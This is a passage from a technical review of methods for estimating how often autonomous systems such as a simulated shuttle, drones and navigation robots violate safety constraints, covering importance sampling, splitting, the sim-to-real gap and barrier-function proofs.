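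Warner and colleagues also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generator of whole error sequences. The method repeatedly keeps the 30 percent of sequences with the smallest margins and retrains the generator on them. It caused only nine collisions in 300 test runs, but they were more varied and, the researchers judged, more likely to happen.

### Weighting dangerous scenarios

Importance sampling also draws dangerous scenarios more often than they would occur, but corrects for this when it counts them. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x under the declared scenario distribution, and Q(x) its probability under the distribution that the developer actually samples from, called the proposal. Each run gets the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), and the estimate from N runs is:

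p̂ = (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ) × vᵢ

Here vᵢ is 1 if run i contains a violation and 0 if it does not. A scenario that the proposal draws 500 times too often counts as 1/500 of a run. The estimate is correct on average if the proposal can produce every scenario that leads to a violation.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on 0.1 percent of the shuttle's trips, and the developer includes such a pedestrian in half of the test runs:

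| | Share of scenario distribution | Share of test runs | Weight | Runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian behind van | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 1,000 | 10 |
| All other trips | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 1,000 | 0 |

The estimated violation rate is 10 × 0.002/2,000, or 1 in 100,000 trips. In 2,000 random trips, the developer would have seen about two such pedestrians and probably no violation. Reducing the standard error to 10 percent of the estimate takes about 20,000 targeted runs, compared with 10 million random ones.

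The saving depends on the other trips being safe, and the table gives only weak evidence that they are. A thousand runs without a violation put an upper bound of 0.3 percent on those trips' violation probability, which is 300 times the estimate of 0.001 percent. A single violation in those runs would have raised the estimate to about 0.1 percent.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give an upper bound that allows for this. They draw a share α of runs from the suspected failure region and the rest from the ordinary distribution, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With permitted error β and sample variance V of the weighted results, the bound is:

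p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

In the shuttle example, W is 2, so at 95% confidence the last term alone is 0.86%. Reducing that term to 1 in 100,000 would take 1.7 million runs, whereas by the rule of three, 300,000 random runs without a violation give a bound of 1 in 100,000. Importance sampling is therefore much better at measuring a known source of violations precisely than at showing that there is no other source.

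### What the method saved in experiments

The bound worked well for a simulated quadrotor drone that had to stay within a height range. With a million runs and a permitted error of one in a million, Dietrich and colleagues obtained an upper bound of 1.38 percent on the failure probability, compared with 1.43 percent from plain sampling. A reference estimate from 100 million plain runs was 1.37 percent. This checks the formula well, but not for rare failures, since the failure probability here is above 1 percent.

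Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) tested rarer failures in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. In one of their four systems, a simulated car approached a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Their method learned which disturbances to the pedestrian's movement and the car's perception were dangerous in each state. They repeated each estimate ten times, using 50,000 runs each time, and compared the results with a reference estimate from 10 million plain runs.

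The collision probability was about 1 in 17,000. The average error was 9 percent with importance sampling and 28 percent with plain sampling. For a pendulum that a controller had to keep upright, with a failure probability of about 1 in 51,000, the average error was 6 percent with importance sampling and 81 percent with plain sampling. Plain sampling would need roughly 9 million runs to match the 6 percent error, about 180 times as many as importance sampling used. That factor is uncertain because the reference failure probability comes from 10 million plain runs with only about 196 failures, which gives it a standard error of 7 percent.

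Language models allow tests with much rarer events, because a program can calculate the exact probability that a model produces a given text. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses a copy of the model as the proposal, with its weights changed to make the event more common. It tests this method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For one family of events, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation needed to train the proposal. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95 percent of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average across events. Estimates this accurate can distinguish one in a million from one in a billion,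 but are too rough to compare two similar releases.

An earlier driving study, *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024), combined the search for near-accidents with the estimate of their frequency. The researchers had simulations of 44,911 recorded driving segments from Waymo and set the threshold for a near-accident so that exactly 1 percent qualified. They used a few dozen segments to fit a statistical model that predicted where near-accidents were likely, then estimated the frequency from about 2,250 weighted samples. The estimate's variance was about 15 times lower than with plain sampling, and the samples included 51 percent of all near-accidents instead of 5 percent.

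### Reaching a violation in stages

Splitting methods do not require designing a proposal. They break a rare violation into a series of more common events, each with a smaller margin than the last. Suppose 10 percent of the shuttle's trips have a margin below 2.0 m, 10 percent of those fall below 1.5 m, and so on for 1.0 m, 0.5 m and zero. The violation probability is then 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

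The developer starts with ordinary random trips. Whenever a trip first falls below 2.0 m, the program saves the complete state of the simulator. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes this step for communication networks. The program then restarts several copies from each saved state with new random numbers and records which ones fall below 1.5 m. It uses no more computing time on trips that never fell below 2.0 m. Multiplying the shares of trips that crossed the threshold at each of the five stages gives the estimate.

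If the runs within each stage were independent, 4,500 runs per stage, or 22,500 in total, would give a standard error of 10 percent. Copies that share a starting state are correlated, so reaching that standard error takes more runs. The developer can fix the levels beforehand or let the program place each new level so that a set share of the current runs reaches it.

Restarting works only if chance still affects the rest of the trip. If the scenario fixes every disturbance at the start, each copy will repeat the original. Subset simulation solves this by making small random changes to the whole scenario. It rejects any change that takes the margin back above the current level and accepts others by a rule that preserves the scenarios' relative probabilities. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing, reports that practitioners already use similar techniques, but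 that scenarios with many variables remain a key limitation.

Parulekar and Liu extend splitting to language models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). Their method changes a model's internal activations in stages until the model would produce a chosen word. It was more accurate than the strongest alternative on two of three small models and nearly tied with it on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the alternative could score better because it tended to overestimate. A developer making a safety claim might well prefer overestimates.

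### Mapping safe and unsafe conditions

An engineer may also want to know which conditions are dangerous, such as the speeds and distances at which the shuttle can no longer stop in time. MARGInS (Model-based Analysis of Realizable Goals in Systems), a NASA software tool, maps the boundary between conditions that lead to violations and those that do not. This boundary separates scenarios or parameter settings, whereas the constraint boundary separates states within a run.

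Yuning He's *MARGInS* describes a tool that searches for the boundary between safe and unsafe outcomes. The user connects a simulator, selects the variables to change and supplies a check that returns "safe" or "unsafe". The tool fits a statistical model to the first results and uses it to estimate the probability of each outcome at untested values. It then places new tests near the estimated boundary, where the two outcomes are about equally likely, and updates the model. Finally, it describes the boundary with geometric shapes or an equation. In one example, it plots which combinations of speed and bank angle take an unmanned aircraft into a forbidden zone. In another, it maps where a neural network's predictions of a Boeing 747's motion deviate too far from a detailed simulator. The paper's plots show a clearer boundary than random sampling produced, but it doesn't report how many fewer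 tests the tool needed.

A sharp boundary between safe and unsafe scenarios can be misleading when chance affects the outcome. *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Sharifi, 2024) treats the boundary as probabilistic because pedestrians in a simulator may move randomly and a neural network may respond very differently to similar inputs. For the shuttle, the developer could set the boundary where the violation probability reaches 1 percent and run each nearby scenario with several evaluation seeds.

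The map alone does not give an overall violation probability, because an unsafe region may be large but rarely visited. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the assurance company DNV, explains how the method of Dietrich and colleagues, one of whom works at DNV, combines the map with how often each region is visited. The developer finds the likely failure region, tests it more often and then weights the results.

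### When a search finds nothing

Suppose adaptive stress testing runs the shuttle 10,000 times and finds no violation. The developer cannot apply the rule of three, because the search did not draw those runs independently from the scenario distribution. The shuttle may be safe, or the search may be bad at finding its failures.

A single setting can greatly change how often a search finds violations. Warner and colleagues tested the same truck planner in the same scenario, in trials of 300 runs each, and changed only the learning rate, which controls how strongly each result changes the search program. The search caused collisions in 96 percent of runs at a learning rate of 0.0003, but in only 3 percent at 0.001.

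Methods that do estimate probabilities can fail in the same way and return exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu report that importance sampling over a language model's inputs often returned zero because it found no input that triggered the rarest words. Such a zero means that the search did not find the event, so the developer should not report it as a probability.

To test the search, the developer can plant a fault, such as a delay in the shuttle's brake, or use an old release with known violations, and check whether the search finds the violations. If it does, "no violation found in 10,000 search runs" is a useful description of the search effort, but any bound on the violation probability has to come from separate random runs.

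### When the weights hide a group of violations

The pendulum in Delecki and colleagues' experiment can fall to the left or to the right. One of their baselines, the cross-entropy method, repeatedly adjusts its proposal towards the failures it has found. It learned to push in only one direction, so its estimates were about 54 percent too low. The ten repetitions had a spread of only 5 percentage points, so a developer who judged the estimate by its repeatability would have missed the error. In the Waymo data, the method also concentrated on some of the failure regions, and its samples included less than 10 percent of the near-accidents.

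Such an error may become visible only when the sample includes a run from the neglected group, with a huge weight. A low effective sample size of the violations, (Σw)²/Σw², is a useful warning sign. In the shuttle example, the ten violations have equal weights, so their effective sample size is 10. Adding one violation from the ordinary trips would reduce it to about 1, because that run's weight would dominate the sum. Long runs are especially prone to this problem because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at every time step. A ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 steps gives a weight of about 21,000.

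But a high effective sample size is weak evidence if the neglected group has not appeared in any run. The developer should keep a share of runs on the ordinary distribution, which also protects against an inaccurate map. In the quadrotor test, the learned failure region missed some of the failures. It also helps to start several searches from different scenarios and to use a proposal with one part for each known group. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates with such mixtures for probabilities down to 10⁻⁵.

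The developer can also test the method on a more common event. If the method estimates that 1 percent of trips have a margin below 1.0 m, then 10,000 random trips should contain about 100 such trips. A count far from 100 shows that something is wrong, though a count near 100 does not guarantee that the method is right about violations.

Splitting can also miss a group of violations. If most small margins come from late braking, the first stage may contain mostly late-braking trips and none in which the sensor fails to detect a pedestrian. Later stages copy only what the first stage found. Repeating the whole procedure with more starting runs can reveal this, because the estimate will occasionally jump.

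### When the violation is not real

A search that rewards small margins will favour scenarios in which a simulator error produces them. For example, a simulated pedestrian might jump half a metre between two time steps, or a programming error might make the shuttle's wheels lose their grip. The developer should replay each violation with a shorter time step and, if possible, in another simulator. If the violation disappears, the developer should fix the simulator and repeat the search, because the error may have steered it away from real violations.

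Other violations are physically possible, but no controller could have prevented them. Of the nine truck collisions from diffusion-based sampling, avoiding four would have required harder braking than the truck could produce, while Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. An engineer looking for faults in the planner can set the unavoidable violations aside, but they still count towards the violation probability if the declared distribution includes them.

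Improbable scenarios cause fewer problems in an estimate than in a search because the estimate gives them little weight. But the weights are accurate only if the declared distribution is, and a distribution is hardest to check at its extremes. Under a bell curve, a sensor error of more than four standard deviations in one direction has a probability of about 1 in 32,000. Under a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the probability is about 1 in 560. If all the violations depend on such errors, the developer should calculate the estimate with each distribution and report both results, unless measurements of the sensor can show which distribution is right.

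## Carrying a simulated result over to the real system

If the shuttle's real sensor makes large errors more often than the simulator assumes, the simulator may underestimate the violation probability. This is an example of the simulator gap, the difference between how runs turn out in the simulator and in reality. More runs will not reduce this gap, because they reduce only sampling error, the difference between the violation rate a developer observes and the simulator's own violation probability.

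*SPiDR* (2025), a method for training robots safely in simulation, bounds how far simulated motion can differ from real motion, with separate terms for the two kinds of error. Two terms shrink as the number of samples grows, but the term for mismatch between model and robot stays the same.

### Adding the gap to the bound

Let δ be the largest difference between the probability of any event in the simulator and its probability in reality. "The run contains a violation" is one such event, so its real and simulated probabilities differ by at most δ:

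p_real ≤ p_sim + δ

The developer does not know p_sim, but has an upper bound B on it at 95% confidence. Whenever B is correct, p_real is at most B + δ. With 300 clean runs B is 1 percent, so if δ is 5 percent, the real violation probability is at most 6 percent. Further runs soon stop helping:

| Clean simulated runs | Bound in the simulator | Bound in reality if δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 6.0% |
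| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 5.0001% |

This is a worst case. A simulator with unusually reckless pedestrians may produce more violations than the real street, but the developer needs evidence that it does. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, point out that Vincent and colleagues extend their bounds to real robots by assuming a gap between simulation and reality, so the result is valid only if that assumption is correct.

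The δ in this formula applies to a whole run, and small errors at each step can add up. If the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by 0.01 percent at each of the 3,600 steps in a six-minute trip, δ for the trip could be as high as 36 percent. Guaranteeing a δ of 5 percent this way requires an error of at most 0.0014 percent per step. For the same reason, *RECREG* (2026), a method for blocking unsafe actions, divides its permitted model error by the number of steps.

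### Where simulators go wrong

Physical properties are a common source of error. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) gives the example of a robot that learns in simulation to hit a hockey puck without knowing the real friction. Several small errors can also add up. Suppose the simulated shuttle brakes from 5 m/s and stops with its 0.6 m margin intact. If the real brakes achieve 2.7 m/s² instead of 3, the shuttle needs another 0.46 m to stop. If they also respond 0.05 s later than in the simulator, it travels a further 0.25 m. Either error alone leaves some margin, but together they add 0.71 m and cause a violation.

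Sensors can fail in ways that a model of the vehicle's motion leaves out. *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers* (Ghosh, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) describes a car that follows lane markings with a camera. Its lane detection fails when another car or its shadow covers the markings. Errors can also combine across components. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle and plans a path through it, and a delay in carrying out its commands then leaves too little time to stop.

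Contact is difficult to simulate, and *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a real robot may place objects as accurately as it did in simulation while exceeding its force limits. Agreement on success rates is therefore weak evidence about safety. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six robot controllers, each tested in the same 90 sessions, but a simulator could achieve this correlation and still miss every violation.

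People near the shuttle may also behave differently than they do in the simulation. Simulated pedestrians might always step back from the shuttle, while real ones might learn that it always stops and start walking in front of it. This difference would appear only after the shuttle entered service.

Finally, the scenario distribution may omit situations that occur in reality. If 2 percent of real trips involve an electric scooter and the simulator has none, δ is at least 2 percent, even if the simulator is perfect for all other trips. Developers often vary friction, mass and other settings at random during training to help the controller cope with more conditions. Tangri and Calliess (2026) explain in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* that this shrinks the gap between simulation and reality but does not certify that a particular controller is safe in a particular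 place.

### Collisions in successful runs

A single simulator setting can change both how often a robot succeeds and how often it seems to collide. Pham, Luong and Le (2026) studied this in *Successful but Unsafe* using VLN-SAFE, a test for simulated robots that follow written directions through scanned buildings. They ran six published agents on 1,839 routes. A run counts as a success if the agent stops within 3 m of its goal, even if it touched something on the way.

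In the usual setting, an agent that moves into a wall slides along it. Pham and colleagues repeated the runs with a blocking setting, in which the simulator rejects the forward step and the agent stays at or near its position. The last column of the table is the success rate with sliding multiplied by the share of those successes that involved no contact.

| Agent | Success, sliding | Success, blocking | Successes with contact, sliding | Successes with contact, blocking | Success without contact, sliding |
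|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 31.4% | 56.8% | 48.4% | 29.2% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 50.5% | 41.7% | 42.3% | 37.7% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 41.5% | 40.2% | 31.8% | 34.0% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 27.7% | 38.5% | 17.6% | 34.4% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 12.1% | 40.9% | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 10.4% | 41.5% | 20.9% | 12.9% |

With sliding enabled, between 38.5 and 56.8 percent of successful runs included contact. OmniNav has the highest success rate but drops to fourth place if only runs without contact count. The median first contact came 32 to 46 percent of the way through a run, well before the goal. On a second set of 1,223 longer routes, two agents had contact in 78.3 and 79.1 percent of their successful runs.

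Blocking lowered the success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. It also lowered the share of successes that involved contact for five of the six agents, but this does not mean that they moved more safely. Blocking turned 44 to 91 percent of the successes with contact under sliding into failures, compared with 11 to 42 percent of the successes without contact. The average share of steps with a collision rose from 4.0–8.0 percent to 13.9–62.4 percent because agents kept pressing against the same obstacles.

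The definition of contact mattered just as much. Pham and colleagues counted a contact whenever the simulator shortened a forward step at the edge of the area where the agent can move. Some other programs count contact only when the agent hardly moves, here less than 0.1 mm. A sliding agent keeps moving, so that rule missed 77.7 to 87.6 percent of the runs with contact. For ETP-R1, the share of successful runs counted as having contact was 6.4 percent under that rule, instead of 41.7 percent.

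The conclusion can even depend on how collisions are counted. Pham and colleagues added a guard that stops a forward step if the depth camera shows an obstacle too close or if the same step has already failed. With blocking, the guard reduced ETP-R1's collision steps from 18.1 to 3.2 per run. But the number of separate collisions, counting consecutive steps as one, went from 2.60 to 2.65, because the guard broke long contacts into short ones. Across five agents, the guard raised success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 points with blocking. With sliding, it left success rates almost unchanged but raised the rate of success without contact by 4.1 to 12.4 points.

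Sliding and blocking are in effect two simulators of the same robot. OmniNav's success rate differs by 36 points between them, so δ between the two is roughly 36 percent or more. Yet only three of the papers with standard results that Pham and colleagues surveyed state which setting they used. Neither setting shows whether a real robot would scrape along the wall, stall or knock over a lamp. The test does not measure force or damage and includes no moving people, and the researchers did not try the guard on a physical robot.

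### Correcting simulated runs with real ones

To measure the gap, a developer can run the same scenario in both places. For the shuttle, this could mean moving a dummy pedestrian across a test track, recreating the scene in the simulator and comparing the two margins. A few such pairs can then correct the average of many simulated runs, a method called prediction-powered inference:

estimated real average = average of many simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

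Suppose the margin averages 1.5 m over 1,000 simulated trips, and in 60 trips run both in the simulator and on the real system, the real margin averages 0.2 m less than the simulated one. The estimated real average is then 1.3 m. This estimate can be more precise than the average of the 60 real margins alone, because trips with small real margins often have small simulated margins too, so the differences between the two vary less than the real margins do.

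Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested the method on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items, with each attempt scored from 0 to 1. With 60 pairs and 700 further simulated objects, the 90% confidence interval for the average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. The method saved over 25 percent of the real trials needed to reach that width without simulation, and the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With a second controller, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving just over 20 percent. When they left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation gave no benefit. In one test they drew up to 50,000 simulated results, but the interval stopped narrowing within 5,000 because the 60 paired differences limited how narrow it could get.

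Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give a formula for the saving with a closely related method. With n pairs, k further simulated runs and correlation ρ, the variance of the estimated average is:

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × variance of the real results

With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.72 removes about half of the variance, while removing 90 percent requires a correlation of 0.95. The paper describes measuring the worst outcomes as critical but outside its focus.

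Simulated and real trials cannot always be paired exactly. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on simulations, older releases and other robots to predict the real result, then corrects the network's predictions with real trials from the intended conditions. This reduced the variance of the estimate by up to 38.4 percent, a reduction that would otherwise require about 60 percent more real trials.

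Chen and Weng use simulators to bet on the next real outcome. The bets determine how quickly real outcomes rule out wrong values of the average, but only real outcomes count as evidence, so a bad simulator widens the confidence interval without making it invalid. Their intervals were narrower than those of other methods by about 10 percent with up to 10 real trials and 32 percent with up to 30.

None of these methods can prove from a few clean real trials that violations are rare. After 30 clean real trials, a method that assumes nothing about the gap between the simulator and the real system cannot give a valid upper bound on the violation rate below 9.5 percent, the same limit as without a simulator.

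Real trips made with an earlier controller can also provide evidence. Tangri and Calliess train a new controller in simulation but test it on trips recorded under the old one. As in importance sampling, they weight the recorded costs by how much more or less likely the new controller was to choose the same actions. A poor simulator then only increases the amount of real data needed. The old controller must choose partly at random, so that it sometimes takes the actions the new one would take. The guarantee limits the average cost, not the probability of a violation. To cover repeated updates, they divide the permitted error among them in portions of a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on, which never add up to more than the whole.

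### Subtracting the gap from the margin

The developer can also use the margin to allow for the gap. Let d be the largest distance, at any moment, between the path a controller produces in the simulator and the path it produces in reality. If the simulated shuttle always stays more than d outside its limit and the pedestrians move identically in both, the real shuttle stays outside the limit too. The developer can therefore subtract d from the simulated margin. With a margin of 0.6 m and a d of 0.4 m, 0.2 m remains. If real pedestrians can also be up to 0.3 m from their simulated positions, the developer has to subtract 0.7 m, which leaves no margin.

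Ghosh and colleagues estimate such a distance by running the model and the system in N random scenarios and taking the largest value. To have at most a probability β that more than a share ε of scenarios exceed it, they require:

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + 1)

For ε = 1% and β = one in a million, this gives 2,964 paired runs. Wilks' rule gives the same guarantee with 1,375 runs. Lowering the confidence to 95% reduces that to 299.

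Suppose the largest distance in 299 paired trips is 0.4 m, covering the pedestrians as well as the shuttle. A real violation then requires either a simulated margin of at most 0.4 m or a distance above 0.4 m. If 10,000 separate simulated runs all have margins above 0.4 m, the probability of a simulated margin of 0.4 m or less is at most 0.03 percent. The paired trips limit the probability of a distance above 0.4 m to at most 1 percent. The probability of a real violation is therefore at most 1.03 percent, with 90 percent confidence because each of the two bounds has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. More simulated runs could remove only the 0.03 percent.

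Subtracting the largest distance can leave too little room to operate, so Ghosh and colleagues also propose a smaller correction. It is the largest margin the model had in any pair where the model satisfied the constraint and the system violated it. In one test, a drone had to stay between 0.5 and 2.5 m above the ground, and the model overestimated its thrust. The ordinary correction was 0.49 m, and subtracting it at both ends leaves about 1 m of the 2 m range. The new correction was 0.1 m, which leaves 1.8 m.

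The smaller correction depends on seeing the system fail. This was harmless in the experiments because the "real" systems were also simulations. If a real shuttle has no violations in its paired trials, the correction is zero, even if the next trial would have produced one.

The gap may also vary from state to state, for example if hard braking is more difficult to model than steady driving. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) trains a neural network to estimate the gap for each state, with a guarantee that also covers states missing from the data. But it measures the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator, so the gap between that simulator and reality remains unmeasured.

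### When δ comes from a few real trials

Suppose the developer runs 59 paired trials and the real shuttle never violates its constraint. The observed gap is zero, but the data are consistent with a real violation on up to 5 percent of trips where the simulator shows none. Adding the simulator's 1 percent gives 6 percent again. But the 59 real trials alone already show that the violation probability is below 5 percent, so using them to estimate δ and adding it to the simulated bound gives a looser bound.

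Simulated runs add evidence about the real system only if the gap between simulated and real results measured in some trials also holds in others. A developer might collect 3,000 pairs of simulated and real results from earlier releases, find a small gap and apply it to a new release that has never driven on a street. This is reasonable if the gap depends mainly on the simulator, but a new controller can change it. Wang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. A controller trained in the simulator may therefore exploit simulator errors that earlier releases never encountered.

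Pairs of simulated and real runs from a dry test track provide little information about braking in the rain, and pairs from ordinary traffic may miss errors that appear only during emergency braking. The developer can run extra pairs in such conditions, but has to estimate the gap between simulation and reality separately for each condition, from fewer trials.

Some formulas include a penalty for having too few real trials but do not give its size. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), the average real cost can exceed its limit by at most a constant times the error in the robot's estimated properties. This penalty disappears if the error is negligible. But the developer does not know the robot's true properties, so calculating the penalty requires a separate bound on the error.

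## When zero violations can be claimed, and how to word the claim

Clean runs can lower the upper bound on the violation probability but never bring it to zero, so a claim that no violation is possible needs other support. If there are finitely many cases, a program may be able to check them all. Otherwise the developer needs a proof.

### Checking every case

Suppose a small program on the shuttle controls the door. It keeps track of the door (open, closing or closed), the speed in whole metres per second from 0 to 6, the brake (on or off) and whether a passenger has asked to get out. That makes 3 × 7 × 2 × 2 = 84 states. The constraint is that the door must be closed whenever the shuttle is moving.

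A checking program begins with every permitted starting state. From each one, it computes the next state for every possible input, such as a passenger pressing the button. It adds any new states to a list and repeats the process from those until no new states appear. With 84 states and four possible inputs, it computes at most 84 × 4 = 336 next states. If the finished list contains no state in which the shuttle moves with its door open or closing, no sequence of inputs, however long, can cause a violation.

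The check works only if the door program is deterministic, meaning that the same state and input always lead to the same next state. If the door can jam, the developer has to include the jam as another input.

The driving task has too many states to check every one. On a street of 50 m by 10 m, a grid with points 0.1 m apart has 50,000 positions. Six pedestrians can occupy them in about 10²⁸ ways, not counting their speeds. Real pedestrians can also stand between the points.

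The same difficulty appears in much smaller problems. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated vehicle with three state variables: sideways position, speed and heading. The researchers tested a recovery controller from a grid of about 4.9 million starting states. The vehicle and controller were deterministic, so one run from each state was enough to show what happens from that state. But the vehicle can also start between grid points, so the grid gives only an estimate of how many states the controller can recover from. For a drone with ten state variables, a full grid was impractical, so the researchers sampled 3,584 starting states.

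### A set of states that the controller never leaves

A proof can cover infinitely many states using an invariant set, which is a set of permitted states where some controller can keep the system forever. The set of all permitted states is usually not invariant, because it includes states from which the shuttle can no longer stop in time.

The constraint that includes the stopping distance does define an invariant set, at least for a pedestrian who stands still:

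g₂ = distance − 2.0 m − v²/(2b) ≥ 0

While the shuttle brakes at rate b, its distance to the pedestrian and its stopping distance v²/(2b) both shrink at rate v, so the changes cancel and g₂ stays constant. For example, at 10 m and 5 m/s with b = 3 m/s², g₂ is 3.8 m, and full braking stops the shuttle 5.8 m from the pedestrian. If the shuttle starts with g₂ at zero or more and brakes fully whenever g₂ reaches zero, it will never come closer than 2.0 m. This algebra covers every distance and speed without a test run.

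A control barrier function h, which is zero on the boundary of the invariant set, allows smoother driving than waiting until the last moment and braking fully. The controller may choose any action that satisfies:

dh/dt ≥ −k × h

Here k is a positive constant. With k = 4 per second, h may fall at up to 2 m/s when it is 0.5 m, but at only 0.2 m/s when it is 0.05 m. If h always fell at the fastest permitted rate, it would follow h₀e^(−kt), which approaches zero without reaching it.

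Finding a suitable h is the hard part. At every state in the set, at least one action must satisfy the inequality, and the brakes or motors must be strong enough to carry it out. One standard method computes the set on a grid of states, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### A proof that uses a backup controller

The method in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* does not compute the whole set in advance. It works in four steps:

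1. The engineers choose a steady condition and a small base set of states around it, and prove that a simple controller keeps the system in that set. The drone must stay below 3 m, and its steady condition is hovering at 2 m. Anywhere in its base set, it is below 2.49 m. The proof uses a quantity similar to energy, which the simple controller always reduces.
2. A neural network learns to steer the system into the base set quickly without a violation. Together with the simple controller, it forms the backup controller.
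3. At every decision, a program computes where the backup controller would take the system from its current state, looking 2 seconds ahead for the drone. If that path contains no violation and ends in the base set, the current state belongs to the covered set.
4. A second network, trained for the actual task, proposes an action. A safety layer then replaces it with the closest action that satisfies barrier conditions along the backup path. If the proposed action already satisfies them, the layer leaves it unchanged.

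The covered set is invariant because the backup controller can always keep the system inside it. If the controller can reach the base set from the current state, it can also do so from the next state on the same path, and it can stay in the base set once there. The backup controller's action therefore always satisfies the barrier conditions, so the safety layer always has at least one permitted action.

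This is also why the proof doesn't require the learned backup controller to be good. A poor controller fails to reach the base set from many states, and the covered set excludes those states. The system then has fewer states to operate in, but the proof still holds.

According to the theorem, a system that starts in the covered set satisfies its constraint at every later decision, whatever the task network proposes. This holds even if the task network is untrained, although the system would then fly badly.

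### The conditions of the theorem

The guarantee depends on five conditions:

1. The developer knows the equations of motion, and they are deterministic. The theorem makes no allowance for wind, worn brakes or sensor noise, and the researchers tested the method only in simulation.
2. The base set has a valid proof, which must respect the limits of the motors.
3. Every run starts in the covered set. In the experiments, the researchers drew possible starting states and kept only those from which the backup controller succeeded.
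4. The safety layer enforces its conditions exactly. The theorem applies them at every moment along the backup path, but the program checks 21 moments for the vehicle and 101 for the drone. The numerical solver also stops once its error is below a small tolerance.
5. The controller decides often enough. It holds each action constant until the next decision, and a vehicle that travels at 5 m/s and decides 20 times a second moves 25 cm in between. The guarantee extends to the time between decisions only if the rate is "sufficiently fast" and the motion is smooth enough. The theorem gives no minimum rate.

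The third condition can exclude many states. The vehicle's covered set contained about a third of the region the researchers considered. The drone's backup controller succeeded from 84 percent of the sampled states, but from only 69 percent of those near the ceiling. No controller could keep the system safe from some of the excluded states, but the backup controller could recover from others if it had more time. When the researchers retrained the vehicle's backup controller with 3 seconds to reach the base set instead of 1, it covered 98 percent of the states that some controller could keep safe at the one speed they measured.

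### What happened without the layer, and with another method

The drone controller that followed its path best had a violation in all 1,000 test runs when researchers switched off the layer that corrects its task network's actions. At the worst moment of each run, the drone was an average of 0.49 m above the ceiling. The layer had corrected the network's actions throughout training, so the network had never needed to learn to avoid the ceiling. The proof applies only to the network and the layer together, so a developer has to name both when stating which version is safe.

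Model predictive shielding (MPS), one of the baselines, also aims at provable safety and uses a recovery controller and a base set. It accepts the task network's action if the recovery controller could still reach the base set afterwards. Otherwise, the recovery controller takes over.

In lane keeping, with 20 decisions a second, MPS was safe in 97.8 percent of 10,000 runs, so about 220 runs contained a violation. The worst violation was 0.67 m beyond the lane limit. The researchers suspect that rapid switching between the two controllers near the boundary caused the violations, but they did not isolate the cause. The violations came from more than one of the ten trained controllers, since even the worst was safe in 96.8 percent of its runs. In the drone task, MPS had no violations.

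If a developer had tested one of these lane-keeping controllers with an average violation rate, 30 runs would have had about an even chance of showing no violation. Before claiming that violations are impossible, the developer has to check that the actual program meets each condition of the proof, including how often it makes decisions, even if the test record is clean and the method comes from the provably safe group.

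### What test runs add to a proof

Tests check the implemented program, whereas a proof covers only a mathematical model. If a controller with a safety proof violates its constraint in a test, one of the proof's conditions does not hold, the program contains an error, or the proof is wrong. Runs without violations put an upper bound on how often such problems cause violations in the declared scenarios. Tests also measure performance, which a safety proof need not cover.

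Tests on real hardware are especially useful because they can expose differences between the model and the machine. *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems* (Akella and Ames, 2022) reports tests of the Robotarium, a group of small wheeled robots that researchers can operate remotely. The robots' controller includes a filter, based on a barrier function, meant to prevent collisions. In each run, three robots drove for 3 seconds from random starting positions towards random goals. None of the 100 simulated runs violated the required separation, but one run in 100 on the physical robots did.

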